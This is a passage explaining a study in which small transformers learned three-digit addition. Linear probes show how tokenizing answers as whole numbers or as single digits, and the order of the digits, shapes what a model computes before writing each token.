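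### Whole numbers and single digits

The choice of output tokens also determines how much a model must compute at one position. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some models produced an answer such as 578 as a single token, while others produced it as three tokens, one for each digit. They varied the form of the input numbers separately, which gave four combinations. They wrote numbers with the units digit first, so that a model could compute each digit of the answer without using the later ones.

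Baeumel and colleagues then used linear probes to read each digit of the answer at the equals sign, just before the model began to write it. When the answer was one token, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. When it was three tokens, they could read only the units digit, and accuracy on the other two stayed near the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The form of the input made little difference. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a model computes what the loss at that position requires, and that the loss does not directly reward computing more.

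Reversing the order of the digits tested this idea. With the hundreds digit first, the model has to compute whether the tens produce a carry before it can write anything, even though the loss at that position still covers only one digit. The later digits became partly readable.

| Input numbers | Digit of the answer | Units first (%) | Hundreds first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| single digits | second | 11 | 29 |
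| single digits | third | 10 | 13 |
| whole numbers | second | 12 | 69 |
| whole numbers | third | 18 | 56 |

The carry explains only part of this accuracy. If the digits being added are evenly distributed, a probe given only whether the tens produce a carry could predict the tens digit about 19 per cent of the time. The measured figures were 29 and 69 per cent, so the models had computed more than the one bit they needed. This is unsurprising, since finding the carry involves adding the tens. Readable information about a later token can therefore be a by-product of computing the current one, with no separate mechanism for looking ahead.

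Predicting a whole number as one token resembles multi-token prediction because the model must determine several digits at one position, but it chooses once among 1,000 answers instead of using a separate head for each digit. Having more of the answer available early did not make these models better at addition. Models that read and wrote whole numbers were right 85.3 per cent of the time, even in the five best checkpoints, while models that read and wrote single digits made no errors on the 500 test problems.
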